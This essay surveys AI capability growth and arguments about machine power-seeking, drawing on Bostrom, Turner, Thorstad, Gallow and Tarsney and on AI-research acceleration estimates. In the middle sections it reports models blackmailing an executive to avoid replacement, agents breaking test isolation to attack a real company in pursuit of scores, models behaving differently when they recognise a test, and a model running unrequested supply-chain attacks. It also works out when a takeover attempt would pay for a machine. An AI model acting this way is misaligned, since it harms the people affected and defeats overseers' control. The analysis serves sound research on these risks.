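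AI systems have also done less well on an employer's everyday work. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the research organisation Epoch AI tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Partly correct work may save very little time if someone has to find the errors. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later test of six models, including newer ones, none of which met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

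OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November 2026, found that demand for freelancers was shifting between kinds of work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. Both companies profit when clients spend money on such projects, so an independent study would be useful. The result fits a pattern in which AI creates some work for people while doing more of the old work itself.

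### Why more code did not mean much more software

The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI tools had increased programmers' coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases, the measure closest to what users get, by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match.

A simple model can explain a gap like this. Suppose a share *p* of the work on a release is writing code, and AI makes that part *s* times as fast. If the rest takes as long as before, the whole release becomes 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*) times as fast. An increase of 180% means that *s* is 2.8. Releases would then rise by 30% if writing code had been about 36% of the work. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, releases would rise by only about 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and fix it.

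This calculation favours the sceptics because it assumes that AI speeds up only one part of the work. If AI also learns to test software and decide what to build, the remaining human share shrinks and the limit rises. Pinker and Narayanan are right that bottlenecks reduce the effect of greater intelligence, but some bottlenecks are themselves intellectual work. Downloads, however, depend on how many hours people have to spend on apps, and better code does not give them more.

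### Laboratory help for beginners

Biology provides a harder test, because laboratory work requires precise instructions. AI systems already outperform experts on some written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial of whether this knowledge helps beginners do practical work. In the trial, 153 novices were given a series of laboratory tasks with both legitimate and dangerous uses. Some could use AI systems from mid-2025, and the others only the internet.

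About 5% of the novices with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with nearly 7% of those without it. The difference was well within what chance could produce. The novices with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, so AI may have helped a little. So few people in either group finished the sequence that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

The result suggests that an unskilled person can fail at a task even with help from an AI that has the necessary knowledge. Beginners may not know what to ask, and may miss details that an expert would mention. But the trial used models more than a year older than the best ones of late 2026. It also provides little evidence about how much AI would help an experienced biologist, who could recognise a good suggestion and carry it out.

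### Which kinds of power are slow to follow?

An AI's power tracks its capability most closely when it can act through a computer, see the result quickly and repeat a success easily. Hacking meets all three conditions. Persuasion by text mostly meets them, though it works only if people keep reading. Freelance work meets them once somebody has given the AI the job. In all three areas, the best systems of 2026 did much more than those of a few years earlier, without new laws, factories or physical bodies.

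Other kinds of power depend on things that faster thinking does not supply, such as the factories and materials in Naam's chip example. A drug trial must last long enough for side effects to appear. Banks lend to borrowers who have repaid earlier loans, and courts recognise the signature of a person or a company but not of a language model. Getting past these limits is likely to take much longer than releasing a better model.

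Patel is right that authority and trust account for much of the power in human society. But *AI is Not Normal Technology* points out that powerful people don't need to be the cleverest, because they can hire clever people. An AI might do the reverse and hire people with the authority and hands it lacks. Pinker's "brain in a vat" would be helpless without human cooperation, but AI systems are already better than professionals at persuading people to cooperate, at least in text.

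### Would robots or human helpers remove the limits?

Robots would deal with some of the physical limits. In an extract quoted in Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic says that its newest model can control robots on tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. A company video shows robots solving a puzzle cube and unscrewing a bottle cap. On a test with a simulated two-armed robot, the model outperformed most AI systems built specially for controlling robots. These are a developer's claims about its own product, and the simulated test doesn't show how well the model would handle real objects. But the claims suggest that software for general-purpose robots may arrive before there are many robots to run it on.

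Somebody would still have to build the robots. If the world had one million capable robots and the number doubled every year, it would take ten years to reach a billion, or five years if it doubled every six months. Robots could help to build other robots, which might shorten the doubling time, but they would also need mines, power stations and spare parts. People could count the factories during those years, which they could not do with copies of a program.

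Many human helpers are already available. A person can rent a warehouse, open a bank account or deliver a parcel, and may not know that the instructions come from a machine. The laboratory trial suggests that difficult work would require skilled helpers, who are fewer and more likely to ask what the work is for.

| What an AI lacks | Would robots supply it? | Would human helpers supply it? |
|---|---|---|
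| Practical skill | Partly, and more as they improve | Yes, if the helpers are already skilled |
| Materials | Partly, once robots can run mines and factories | Yes, if they own or can buy them |
| Time for trials and construction | They can save some by working day and night | Very little |
| Trust | No | Yes, if other people trust the helpers |
| Legal standing | No | Yes, if they sign on the AI's behalf |

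A machine would become powerful much sooner with human helpers than with robots, but it could also lose those helpers. They can get frightened, talk to the police or ask for more money. Cortés's allies stayed with him largely because they wanted the Aztecs beaten, and an AI would similarly do best with people who expected to gain from its success. A company that makes money from an AI, or a government that relies on one for defense, might be a far more dependable helper than anyone the AI had tricked.

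Until robots can run whole supply chains, people could still stop a machine by refusing to work for it, if they knew which work served it.

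## Would capable machines seek power over people?

LeCun thinks a machine would have no drive to dominate unless its designers gave it one. Pessimists reply that it could seek power as a means to something else, much as people seek money. This argument was informal until the mid-2010s, when researchers began trying to prove versions of it mathematically. Philosophers have disputed what the proofs show. More recently, developers and governments have tested what capable agents do when breaking the rules would help them.

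### Bostrom's thesis

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with another goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, so people could not work out its final goal from its intelligence alone.

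Bostrom thought people could still predict some of its instrumental goals. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain things would improve an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples are survival, unchanged goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. The sand-counting machine would have a reason to survive even if it did not fear death, because it could not count sand after being destroyed. Later writers, including Carlsmith, added power, which covers most of the other items.

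The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had earlier called such tendencies "drives". Bostrom disliked the word because people have no drive to fill out tax returns, yet most do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other plans. If Bostrom is right, a machine could seek power without anything like the urges that LeCun attributes to apes but not to computers.

Bostrom allowed for exceptions. An agent might change its own goals to become a more trustworthy partner in a deal, and a program with many copies might not mind losing one of them. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler go further and argue that a rational agent does not have to preserve its goals. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin objects that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and doubts that existing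 accounts support the dangerous version of the thesis.

Most of the dispute, however, is about Bostrom's inference that agents will probably pursue something because it is useful to them. Something can be useful to an agent that has no good reason to pursue it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that a billion dollars might help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he might fail and because he values the time it would take more than the money.

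### Turner's theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to formalize the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They studied an agent in a Markov decision process, a world with a finite number of states, each of which gives the agent some reward. The agent knows where its actions lead and always follows the best plan.

To illustrate the theorem, suppose an agent can shut itself down, enter a small room with two places to settle, or enter a large room with three. It cannot reverse any of these choices, and it is so patient that only the reward of its final place matters. Any six different rewards can be assigned to the six possible endings in 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 ways, and each ending has the highest reward in 120 of them.

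| Choice | Possible endings | Relabellings that make it the best choice | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 1 | 120 | 1/2 |
| Small room | 2 | 240 | 2/3 |
| Large room | 3 | 360 | 3/4 |

The last column gives Turner and colleagues' measure of power, which is how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over the rewards it might have. Here the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down gets only that state's reward, which averages 1/2. The better of two random rewards averages 2/3, and the best of three averages 3/4.

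The general formula for the power of a state *s* is

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

*V*(*s*) is the total reward the agent would collect from *s* onwards if it followed the best plan, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves only the reward the agent can still influence. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures the agent's patience. A reward one step later is worth γ times as much as the same reward now. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

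Turner and colleagues proved that the pattern in the table holds whatever rewards one starts with. If one choice leads to a set of endings that contains a copy of another choice's endings, as three places contain a copy of two, then the agent prefers the larger set in at least as many relabellings as it prefers the smaller. The two counts are equal if every ending has the same reward, because relabelling then changes nothing and the agent has no preference.

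A patient agent with several possible endings therefore tends to avoid shutdown, which is only one of them. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. A living player can still reach thousands of other endings, so for most ways of assigning rewards, the best plan avoids immediate capture by a ghost. This holds even if the rewards are unrelated to the game's usual score.

Turner and colleagues give an example in which one move leads to more power than another but is the best move for only a third of random rewards, so the theorem is not true merely by definition. Similarly, a large airport offers more destinations than a small one, but it is a detour for anyone whose flight leaves from the small one.

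Turner and colleagues said that their results did not prove that superintelligent machines would seek power. Their agents follow perfect plans, which trained systems rarely do, and can see the whole state of their world, which nobody can in real life. They conjectured, but did not prove, that such agents would collect resources at the expense of others. They also noted that counting every relabelling equally leaves out the fact that designers usually try to choose good rewards.

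### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad distinguishes the claim that power would help many agents achieve their goals from the claim that many agents would pursue it. He separates both from a much stronger claim, "catastrophic goal pursuit", that they would pursue so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Wanting some power also does not imply wanting that much, since far more people want a pay rise than want to rule the world.

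Thorstad accepts that machines will probably have slightly wrong goals. A system that gave slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but hardly dangerous. To disempower humanity, a system would have to give far too little weight to what people lost, or so much weight to something else that it outweighed their loss. Thorstad doubts that training errors will grow this large. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could identify what was wrong with the plan, but it is weaker evidence of how an agent would behave, because models can call an action unethical and then take it.

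His first objection to Turner and colleagues is that they prove the wrong premise. They show that an agent would often have reason to avoid shutdown. This might explain why people could not easily stop a machine that was trying to disempower them, but it does not explain why the machine would try. They also define power as being well placed to achieve one's goals, so a machine whose only goal is to save the whales can count as powerful. The objection is sound, although a machine that resisted shutdown would already have taken one important decision away from people. If controlling humanity were the only reliable way to avoid shutdown, the theorem would support the claim that machines would try to disempower people, but Turner and colleagues do not show that it is.

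Thorstad next offers a thought experiment in which designers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large group of harmless states that an agent can never leave and in which it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has ten states, the earlier example has 15 possible endings, and two thirds of the relabellings favour Dreamland. If agents behaved as this count suggests, designers could make them harmless by telling them about Dreamland. But a sensible agent would probably see that the ten states were nearly the same and treat them as one. If so, the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour, and the model's use of a single state for shutdown is no reason to expect the agent to avoid it.

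The remaining objection is that relabelled rewards do not predict what an actual agent will do. An agent that gets 3 points for shutting down, 2 for either place in the small room and 1 for any place in the large room will shut down. Five sixths of the relabellings would send it into one of the rooms, but it acts on its own rewards. Thorstad compares this with his own choice between helping an old lady cross the street and robbing her. If someone swapped the values he places on these outcomes, he would rob her, but it is not just luck that he has the values he does. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would greatly increase the number of relabellings that favour crime without making him more likely to commit one.

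This undermines reading the 720 relabellings as a probability. How likely a machine is to seek power depends on how training shapes its goals, which Turner and colleagues' model leaves out. Thorstad is less convincing when he expects a superintelligence to learn enough morality to prefer its own shutdown to disempowering humanity. Children learn morality from parents who share their biology and many of their feelings, but a machine might learn what people consider right without caring about it, which would be consistent with the orthogonality thesis.

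### What if the goals were random?

Gallow concedes much to the pessimists. He assumes that a superintelligence, which he calls Sia, acts rationally on desires chosen at random from all possible desires, and asks what it would probably do. If Sia's only desire were to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, it would have no reason to hoard resources or improve its own mind, since that would only delay the milk.

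Gallow finds that Sia, an imagined agent with random desires, is exactly as likely to favour one action as the other in any single decision between two. For example, she would be as likely to want to leave a power station alone as to seize it. Turner and colleagues reach a different result partly because their agents can have preferences only about the states they visit, while Sia can care about every feature of what happens, including how she gets there. She might prefer calculating digits of π to spending time on conquest.

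When there are three or more actions, Sia becomes more likely to choose some than others. If one action has a certain outcome, another has two equally likely outcomes and a third has four, with no outcome in common, she chooses them about 38%, 33% and 29% of the time, respectively. This assumes that her value for each outcome is drawn independently from the same bell curve. An average of several random values tends to be less extreme than a single value, so she is somewhat biased towards actions that leave less to chance.

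Gallow finds two other biases. Sia tends to preserve her desires, as Bostrom predicted, and to act in ways that give her more choices later. But having more choices later is not the same as having power over people. Disempowering humanity could even reduce her options, because it would leave her fewer agents to interact with.

The biases can also conflict. An early grab for power may make many later plans possible, but the results of those plans may be very hard to predict. Gallow wrote in an online discussion of a draft of his paper, *Instrumental Convergence?*, that he had no idea which bias would be stronger in such a case. Overall, he concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence is likely to cause an existential catastrophe.

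This is less reassuring than it sounds, because Gallow also proves that if Sia has *n* actions available in a single decision, she will choose each of them with a probability of at least 1/2<sup>*n*−1</sup>. With three actions, each has at least a 25% chance of being chosen. If one of them is an attack on humanity, that risk is unacceptably high. The main reason for comfort is that developers do not choose goals at random, which Gallow set aside for the sake of argument.

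### When absolute power is within reach

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of Bostrom's thesis. He defines power as the range of outcomes an agent can bring about or make more or less likely. If one position gives an agent all the options of another and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If a position extends the agent's options in every direction, as having much more money or computing power might, an agent with almost any goal would prefer it and would accept some risk to reach it. Survival is a typical case, because a surviving agent can still do nothing, which is the only option a destroyed agent has.

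Tarsney's assumptions differ from Gallow's in a way that affects the answer. One position can offer everything another does only if the same outcomes are available from both. If Sia regards curing cancer after conquering the world as a different outcome from curing it in peace, then neither position offers everything the other does. How convincing the thesis is therefore depends partly on how much machines would care about how they achieve a result, as well as the result itself.

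Tarsney finds that, even on his own assumptions, power often cannot be ranked. Most actions make some outcomes easier to reach and others harder. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can give any one outcome a 50% chance, leaving the other three equally likely. The table shows the chance that each agent gets an outcome it likes.

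| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Likes three of the four outcomes | 100% | 83% |
| Likes only one of the four outcomes | 33% | 50% |

An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the one outcome it considers bad, while an agent that is hard to please wants to bring about the one outcome it considers good. No ranking of the two positions by power predicts both agents' choices, so people need to know something about an agent's goals to predict which kind of power it would want.

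The difficulty largely disappears if an agent could gain near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with that power could do nearly everything it could do from any other position. Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to be most useful for predicting the behaviour of machines with a good chance of near-absolute power, and much less useful in a world like today's, where nobody can hope for anything like absolute power and pursuing power often involves sacrifice and danger.

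His reasoning gives a rough test. Suppose a machine values its prospects under peace at *P*, absolute power at *A*, and a failed attempt to seize power at *F*. An attempt makes sense only if its chance of success is greater than (*P* − *F*) / (*A* − *F*). If absolute power is worth 1 and failure 0, a machine whose prospects under peace are worth 0.7 needs a chance above 70%. If people treat it well enough to raise those prospects to 0.95, it needs a chance above 95%. If they are about to delete it and its prospects are worth only 0.1, a chance slightly above 10% is enough. Better prospects under peace therefore make an attempt less worthwhile, and Salib and Goldstein want machines to have property for much the same reason.

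One person can have power without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like mushrooms and green peppers, and who are so deferential that any of them could get whatever topping they asked for. Each has absolute power over the order, in Tarsney's sense. Machines would have a reason to take power from people only if the two wanted different things and neither would give way. Tarsney does not claim that machines will have random goals or that alignment will be difficult, and he does not estimate the probability of a takeover.

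Neither Thorstad nor Gallow denies that power would be useful for many goals. The more worrying claim, that machines would seek power over people, holds for a narrower class of machines: those that want something people would not let them have, care little about what people would lose, and have a good chance of winning. It is also easier to prove for a perfectly rational agent with a fixed goal than for a trained system, which may be inconsistent. None of these authors can calculate how often training will produce such a machine, so evidence about how actual systems behave is more important.

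### Blackmail in a simulated office

In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments on 16 models from several companies. In the best-known experiment, a model managed the email of a fictional company. It learned from emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some models described the blackmail as unethical in their reasoning before carrying it out.

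When the researchers varied the story, they found that a conflict between the model's assigned goal and the company's new plans could lead to harmful behaviour even if nobody threatened to replace the model. This fits Bostrom's reasoning, since blackmail was a way to protect the goal. But several models also blackmailed the executive when their replacement would have pursued the same goal. An agent that cared only about the goal would have had little reason to do so. Those models may have valued their own survival, or may have been continuing the kind of story in which a threatened machine fights back.

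The scenario was very artificial. It put the threat and the secret next to each other and left the model few other ways to prevent its replacement. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. Anthropic said it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

Later models did much better. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a safety report published in September 2025, found almost no blackmail in tests of this kind, but the model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test, it misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. The improvement may therefore be partly real and partly due to the model recognising a scenario that had become famous. The high blackmail rates reported in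 2025 come from older models and can't be assumed to apply to the systems of late 2026.

### Attacks outside the assigned task

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was more serious because OpenAI's agents broke into a real company while taking a test of their hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the evaluation scored them, and less by stealing the answers.

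That finding makes the incident less like an attempted coup, but it was still harmful, because the agents broke into other people's computers to get information that would help them do well. Tarsney counts information as a form of power because it can only add to what an agent can do. In Thorstad's terms, the agents pursued a useful means, but their behavior was far from catastrophic goal pursuit.

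In a controlled test, the UK AI Security Institute placed a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulated environment, with OpenAI's filters for dangerous hacking requests switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Nobody had asked for these attacks, which reach victims through software they trust, and the targets were outside the scope of the task.

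Astra may have completed the attack more often because it was more inclined to break the rules, because it was more skilled, or both. If each model had attempted the attack in 40% of its runs, Astra would have succeeded in 73% of its attempts and Sol in about 16%, and skill would explain the whole difference. If the models were equally skilled, Astra must have tried more than four times as often as Sol. Counting all attempts, including failed ones, would measure inclination better. The number of completed attacks is still the better measure of danger, since an unwanted attack does the same damage under either explanation.

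All these cases come from tests, some of which were designed to elicit misbehavior. They show that capable agents sometimes act against what people want, but not how often agents do so in ordinary work. A company might run an agent ten million times a month without anyone publishing a report on the uneventful runs. If one run in a million went seriously wrong, users would rarely see a problem, but the company would have ten incidents a month.

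### Why did the agents do it?

The simplest explanation for the Hugging Face attack is that training rewarded high scores and the agents looked for ways to get them. METR's finding and the many smaller cases of models cheating on coding tasks support this explanation. It fits the blackmail less well, because the fictional company was not scoring the model for keeping its job, although a habit learned in scored tasks might have carried over.

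Imitation is a better explanation for the blackmail than for the thousands of technical messages about how a test works. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that turn on their makers and people who use secrets as threats. An email archive with an affair and an afternoon deadline reads like the start of a thriller. The technical messages don't follow a familiar plot as closely, though people have also written a lot about hacking. Even if the model was imitating what it had read, the blackmail would do the same harm to an executive in a real company.

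Some incidents may be partly due to badly designed tests. An agent told to attack simulated computers may not realise that it has reached a real one, or may treat every obstacle as part of the exercise. Poor isolation helps to explain how OpenAI's agents could reach another company. It cannot explain the British result, because that attack remained inside the simulation. But if the agent suspected it was in a simulation, it might have thought the attack would hurt nobody.

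The most worrying possibility is that the agents were beginning to seek power because they had learned that it is generally useful. There is little public evidence for this. Even Christiano saw no ambition in OpenAI's agents to take over completely. An agent that had learned to seek power in general would probably collect passwords, money or computing power that its current task did not require, and keep them for later.

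An agent that pursues a score can still end up pursuing power if, as Christiano fears, it goes from studying how it is scored to preventing anyone from correcting the score. Each step requires more control over people than the last. Each is also riskier, so an agent might stop at any of them, and there is no evidence that an existing system would go all the way. It matters more whether training extends or removes this pattern than whether the Hugging Face attack should be called "power-seeking".

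### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers could change one feature of a test at a time and see whether the misbehaviour stops. For each explanation, the table gives the result to expect if it alone accounted for the misbehaviour.

| Change to the test | Pursuit of a score | Imitation | Confusion about the test | General power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent that nobody will score its work | Stops | Continues | Continues | Continues |
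| Describe the same situation in dull, unfamiliar terms | Continues | Becomes rarer | Continues | Continues |
| State clearly which computers are real and forbidden | Continues if breaking the rule helps the score | Continues if the story still calls for it | Stops | Continues if the agent expects to get away with it |
| Leave access within reach that is useless for the task | Agent ignores it | Depends on the story | Agent may take it by mistake | Agent takes it and keeps it |

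The last test would be the most informative. If agents on many unrelated tasks took access they did not need, hid it and later used it for something else, it would be hard to attribute the behavior to a scoring system or a misunderstanding. If increasingly capable agents kept leaving such access alone, the case that they generally seek power would weaken. A single agent's written reasoning would be useful but not decisive, because a model's account of its reasons can be incomplete or false.

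These tests work only if the agents do not detect them. Researchers can reduce this problem by examining records of ordinary work, which agents are less likely to mistake for a test, and by checking whether a model behaves differently when they suppress its recognition that it is being tested. Both methods require access that outsiders usually lack.

Good behaviour is also harder to interpret when an agent has little chance of seizing power. When the odds of success are only 5%, a machine that would seize power at 70% odds looks the same as one that never would. The most relevant tests would therefore have to convince a capable agent that it could take control easily and safely, and more capable agents are harder to fool.

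## Could people keep control as progress speeds up?

LeCun and Narayanan expect AI failures to start small, which would let people fix each problem before a much stronger system arrives. Yudkowsky expects capability to jump past the point where anyone could fix anything. Who is right may depend largely on how fast capability grows. Suppose it has to double ten times between the first serious accident and a system that people could not stop, and society needs six months to learn from a failure. People would have time for 20 rounds of correction if each doubling takes a year, but only one if each takes a month.

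In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) thinks that AI-driven research would probably speed up capability more than it sped up safety work or deliberation by companies and society. He adds that a single misaligned system that helped build its successors could deliberately corrupt all of them.

### Good's intelligence explosion

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic reason to expect a jump in machine intelligence. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

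Progress may not keep speeding up. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that good ideas may get harder to find, and that research may run short of something that greater intelligence can't supply. A machine twice as good at research as its predecessor will make slower progress if the next improvement takes four times as much work.

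### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Economists therefore ask how much software improves as people or machines do more research. They often measure this improvement by the software's efficiency, meaning how little computing it needs to reach a given level of capability. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research doubles.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Each time efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so twice as much research gets done each month. But the next doubling needs 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much research as the last. If that factor is below 2, the next doubling takes less time than the last, and if it is above 2, it takes more. The table assumes the first doubling takes 12 months.

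| *r* | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Months for each of the first five doublings | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 34 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 | 31 years |

Five doublings make the software 32 times as efficient. In the top row, under the formula, every later doubling also happens within the first 41 months, however many there are. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this would really happen, because some limit would stop it first. Software could still improve enormously before reaching that limit. Ord also notes that the model describes more AI labour, not cleverer AI. He considers it something of a lower bound, since machines could also work on their own intelligence.

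Most such models make the rate of improvement proportional to some power of the current level, so any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord shows that this result comes from the choice of formula. If the rate of improvement is instead proportional to *A* × log *A*, where *A* is the current level, growth eventually overtakes every exponential but never reaches infinity.

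Cunningham and colleagues explain that *r* can be estimated by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In the published estimates they collect for the largest models, efficiency grows between 2.5-fold and tenfold a year. Staff at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the supply of chips about 3.3-fold. If research effort as a whole tripled each year, *r* would be between 0.8 and 2.1. The existing data therefore don't show which side of the threshold AI research is on.

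### Chips, experiments and time

The table also assumes that research needs only more researchers. But researchers also need computing to test their ideas. One estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues is that experiments, rather than final training runs, used about 90% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024. If labour and experiments matter equally, doubling AI labour without more computing for experiments adds only half a doubling of research effort, and the loop speeds up only if *r* is above 2. With an *r* of 1.5, progress would accelerate if research needed labour alone, but fade once computing for experiments became the limit.

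Data could also become a limit, as could human judgement about which ideas to try. Some parts of the software have little room to improve. A program that already uses half of what a chip can do can only become twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", which stall once AI has improved the easy parts and the hard parts limit further progress. Revenue from more capable AI could loosen some of these limits by paying for more chips, but chips take time to make and install.

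Ord adds a limit that most models leave out, which he calls generation time. This is the time it takes to get from one AI system to the successor it helps to build. If every generation takes at least three months, progress cannot become infinite within a finite time, however much each generation improves on the last. But the improvements could still get larger, so people might not be able to cope with the next system even if generation time stayed fixed.

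AI progress could become self-sustaining even if people still did some of the research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would happen if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has made it about 9% more productive since coding agents appeared. At that rate, AI speeds up research considerably, but continued acceleration still depends on adding people and chips. They conclude that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining in September 2026 but seemed to be getting stronger.

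### What the time horizons show

The best-known measure of the pace of AI progress is METR's time horizon, which is how long a software task takes a skilled human when a model can complete it half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces it from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's margin of error for the Opus 4.6 figure ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could do some of the hardest tasks in the test. By May, Claude Mythos Preview had reached about 16 hours, according to Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR regards anything above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so the measure can no longer reliably show whether progress is speeding up.

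Critics doubt the lower figures too. Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar for work that has to be reliable. Real work is also often less tidy than the test tasks. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that a computer can score every task, and that few tasks punish mistakes or require cooperation.

Data from inside the companies suggest that this matters a lot. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that AI succeeded 80% of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. If the real figure doubled every four months, a 33-fold gap would close in only about 20 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's figure grew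 far more slowly than that between June and October. This may be partly because staff give AI harder jobs as it improves.

Progress on benchmarks can speed up without any feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A new method like this might raise the pace once and then have little further effect on it.

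### How much of AI research does AI do?

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to doing all of it by the end of that year. A trend this short could easily slow, particularly if the work handed over first was the easiest to hand over.

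METR researchers examined Anthropic's private data from August to October 2026 and published their conclusions on 5 November. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their very uncertain estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

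Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, but the answers could be honest and still consistent with METR's estimate. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, research overall would be only twice as fast.

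METR may also have overestimated the acceleration. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR warned the speed-up might apply only to tasks that a computer can grade, and that Anthropic's earlier progress might have been greater than it seemed. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

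Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. That fear is reasonable, but METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

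A public experiment produced a less dramatic result. METR had six models work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and let each spend up to $10,000 per run. Human volunteers had already cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, found further improvements of only about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimated that people spent about $2,500 on each 1% improvement. People had already found the easy improvements before the models started, and Anthropic has since built stronger models, so the experiment is weak evidence of what Anthropic's newest systems can do on fresh problems.

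Doubling the pace of research once would halve the time people have to prepare. A pace that kept rising would be much more serious. METR found no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but its researchers had changed their minds about bottlenecks several times and were not confident. Zvi thinks a naive extrapolation puts fully automated AI research less than a year away. He notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

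### From mathematics to machine learning

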